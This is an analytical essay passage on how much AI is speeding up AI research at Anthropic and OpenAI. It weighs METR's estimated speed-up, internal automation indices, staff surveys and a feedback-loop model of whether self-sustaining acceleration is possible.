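Output per engineer is closer to the measure used in the models. Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. People still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes their reviews as the new bottleneck. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and AI made that half 8 times as fast, the engineer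 would finish projects only 1.8 times as fast. Waiting for chips to run an experiment limits the gain in the same way.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index that covers research as well as coding. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic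 reported these figures about itself using its own model's ratings, and they don't measure how fast the work goes.

OpenAI's *Research Acceleration* report, also from September, gives a less favorable picture of AI working alone. The futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's models, working without help, completed only 86% of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the length of task they could complete 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. From public benchmarks, Naam would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a 16-fold gap is a good reason not to put benchmark results directly into a takeoff model.

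Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4-fold in a survey it published in April 2026. By October, users of its most capable internal model reported about 12-fold, mostly in informal Slack polls. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

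### Overall progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. METR had access to such evidence from August to October 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 possible.

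METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see an unchanged rate of progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. The economics blog noahpinion observes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Epoch AI's public index has also risen steadily. Before METR's report, Anthropic gave lower estimates of the speed-up, at least 1.5 in September and 1.7 later. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

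A speed-up of 1.9 in overall progress implies a larger one in software, because training compute was growing all along. Suppose that before October 2025 software efficiency tripled each year and training compute grew 4.5-fold, so that effective compute grew 13.5-fold. At 1.9 times that rate, effective compute grows about 140-fold a year. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold, software efficiency has to grow 31-fold a year, which is 3.1 times its old rate. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes software progress about 2.7 times as fast.

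This effect is substantial but far smaller than the 12-fold gain that employees report for themselves. A strict limit on experiment compute would produce such a gap, but so would several other factors.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

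loop strength = return to research × rise in research effort per unit of AI capability × rise in capability per unit of software efficiency

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1.

The return to research is r from the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. For the last quantity, they assume that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, the same as doubling training compute.

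With these values, the loop strength exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

Nobody has measured how much research productivity rises with each point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly, starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If AI now makes research 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, the gain is about 9% a point and the loop strength is 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4-fold gain very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to grow as AI takes over more of the work.

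Research effort in this calculation includes experiment compute, weighted by its share of spending. The weight hardly affects the return to research, because researchers and chips both grew about threefold a year, but it greatly affects the gain per point. If compute has a weight of two thirds in a Cobb-Douglas function, making people 4 times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the gain in research effort should be smaller than the gain for people, but their 9% figure doesn't account for this.

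The calculation doesn't include ρ, so it can't show how the gain per point would change as AI labor outgrew compute.

Naam is more pessimistic. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He argues from diminishing returns rather than a fixed compute ceiling, and expects further acceleration to require exponentially more compute and money.

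The next table compares these estimates and adds one based on METR's figure for Anthropic. In that case, research effort rose 2.7-fold while effective compute rose 140-fold. The last column uses Epoch AI's more recent estimate of tenfold annual software progress instead of threefold.

| Evidence | Loop strength, software progress 3-fold a year | Same, 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold gain applied to all research effort | 0.56 | 1.2 |
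| 4-fold gain applied to people only, compute weight of two thirds | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| METR's speed-up, 80% of it from AI | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | |

The conclusion that the loop is too weak is therefore uncertain if one accepts the 4-fold gain and the faster estimate of software progress. METR's figure is better evidence because it is based on the models the research produced instead of how productive researchers felt. It implies a loop strength well below 1 in both columns, but it may understate the current strength because it averages over a year in which AI's role was growing. If the pace rose steadily and ended the year at 2.8 times the old rate, the loop strength would be about 0.3.

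Progress can still accelerate when the loop strength is below 1, as it has at Anthropic, because companies keep adding chips and people.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the gain per point, which also shows how much compute AI researchers might need. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number for the extent to which improving the AI can substitute for running more copies of it. Older estimates put that number at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, AI researchers would have to use about half of all research spending for the gain to reach 15% a point, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. The actual share isn't public. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so coding can't have used more than 1% of that compute at the start.

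The assumption that better software is as good as more training compute may also fail. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. Better software then helps only until its quality equals training compute, and on frozen hardware the loop strength falls to zero at that point.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine authors, called the calibration a very loose first draft. They didn't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

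### Why the data hardly identify ρ

In the earlier example with fixed compute and α = 0.5, doubling research labor makes research 1.33, 1.38 or 1.41 times as fast when ρ is −1, −0.4 or 0, respectively. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up at Anthropic is far too wide to distinguish these three values.

The curves separate as labor grows, but the larger gains that people now report still don't solve this problem, because α isn't known either. Suppose AI really has increased research labor 12-fold at Anthropic, and that this made software progress 2.7 times as fast. With α set at 0.5, ρ would have to lie between −0.4 and −0.2. With other values of α, the same data can fit every value of ρ in the table.

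| ρ | α that fits | Maximum research speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.48 | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.54 | 22 |
| 0 | 0.60 | No limit |

One measured speed-up is consistent with both the first row and the last. In the first, Anthropic's research is already close to the fastest it could ever be, while in the last it could keep speeding up for as long as AI labor keeps growing.

The 12-fold figure is also a doubtful measure of labor, because a respondent who thinks about finished experiments has already allowed for the wait for chips, while one who thinks about code has not. If labor actually increased 4-fold, the values of α that fit range from 0.16 to 0.28.

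Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Even perfectly accurate answers would mainly help determine α and the penalty for working in parallel. Asking about a hundred times the researchers would separate the values of ρ much better, though no manager has experience of anything like that. With α = 0.5, the answers should be 2.0 at ρ = −1, 3.9 at ρ = −0.4 and 10 at ρ = 0.

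Research budgets could be more informative than research speed. If research labor became so cheap that a cost-minimizing laboratory used twice as much of it for each chip, labor's share of the budget would depend on ρ. With α = 0.5, the share would fall from 50% to 33% at ρ = −1 and to 43% at ρ = −0.4, and stay at 50% at ρ = 0. These differences are much larger than those in research speed. They would be hard to see at present, because companies are also giving AI tasks that it couldn't do before, which separately raises spending on AI labor. The answer would also depend on whether experiments are measured by physical compute or by the number of near-frontier experiments, as it did in Whitfill and Wu's data.

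### Other explanations for a modest speed-up

Incomplete automation could explain the speed-up at Anthropic even if compute is not scarce. In Davidson's 2023 formula, automating 26% of research tasks makes research between 1.35 and 2.5 times as fast, even with unlimited AI labor on those tasks. Claude leads that share of the work under supervision rather than fully automating it, although it also helps with most of the rest.

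AI may also be good only at the easier part of each task. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can't reach all of them. A METR test is consistent with this model. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. That budget covered experiments as well as running the agents, so a fixed supply of chips didn't cause the plateau. However, the curve of progress against spending comes from a single run.

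Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, where Claude already collaborates on more than 90% of the work. It may have mattered more at OpenAI. In a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers adopt better tools within weeks, and most of the delay is in building the tools.

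The explanations predict different responses to a change in resources:

- If compute is scarce, teams with more chips per person should gain more from AI, and additional AI researchers should mostly add to the queue for experiments.
- If automation is incomplete, hiring people for the remaining tasks should still speed up research a lot, and progress should jump when AI learns to do those tasks.
- If adoption is slow, the gain from a given AI model should keep growing for months after its release, without more chips or people.

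Measurement error is harder to test for, because it can hide any of these patterns. METR warned that the benchmark index favors tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the speed-up, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A measure that doesn't depend on benchmark tasks would help. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity improves with larger training runs as well as better methods, so companies would also need to publish figures for training compute.

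METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against a low ceiling that Anthropic has nearly reached, but not against one further off. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic's compute was not held fixed. METR said it had little confidence in its conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

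Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.
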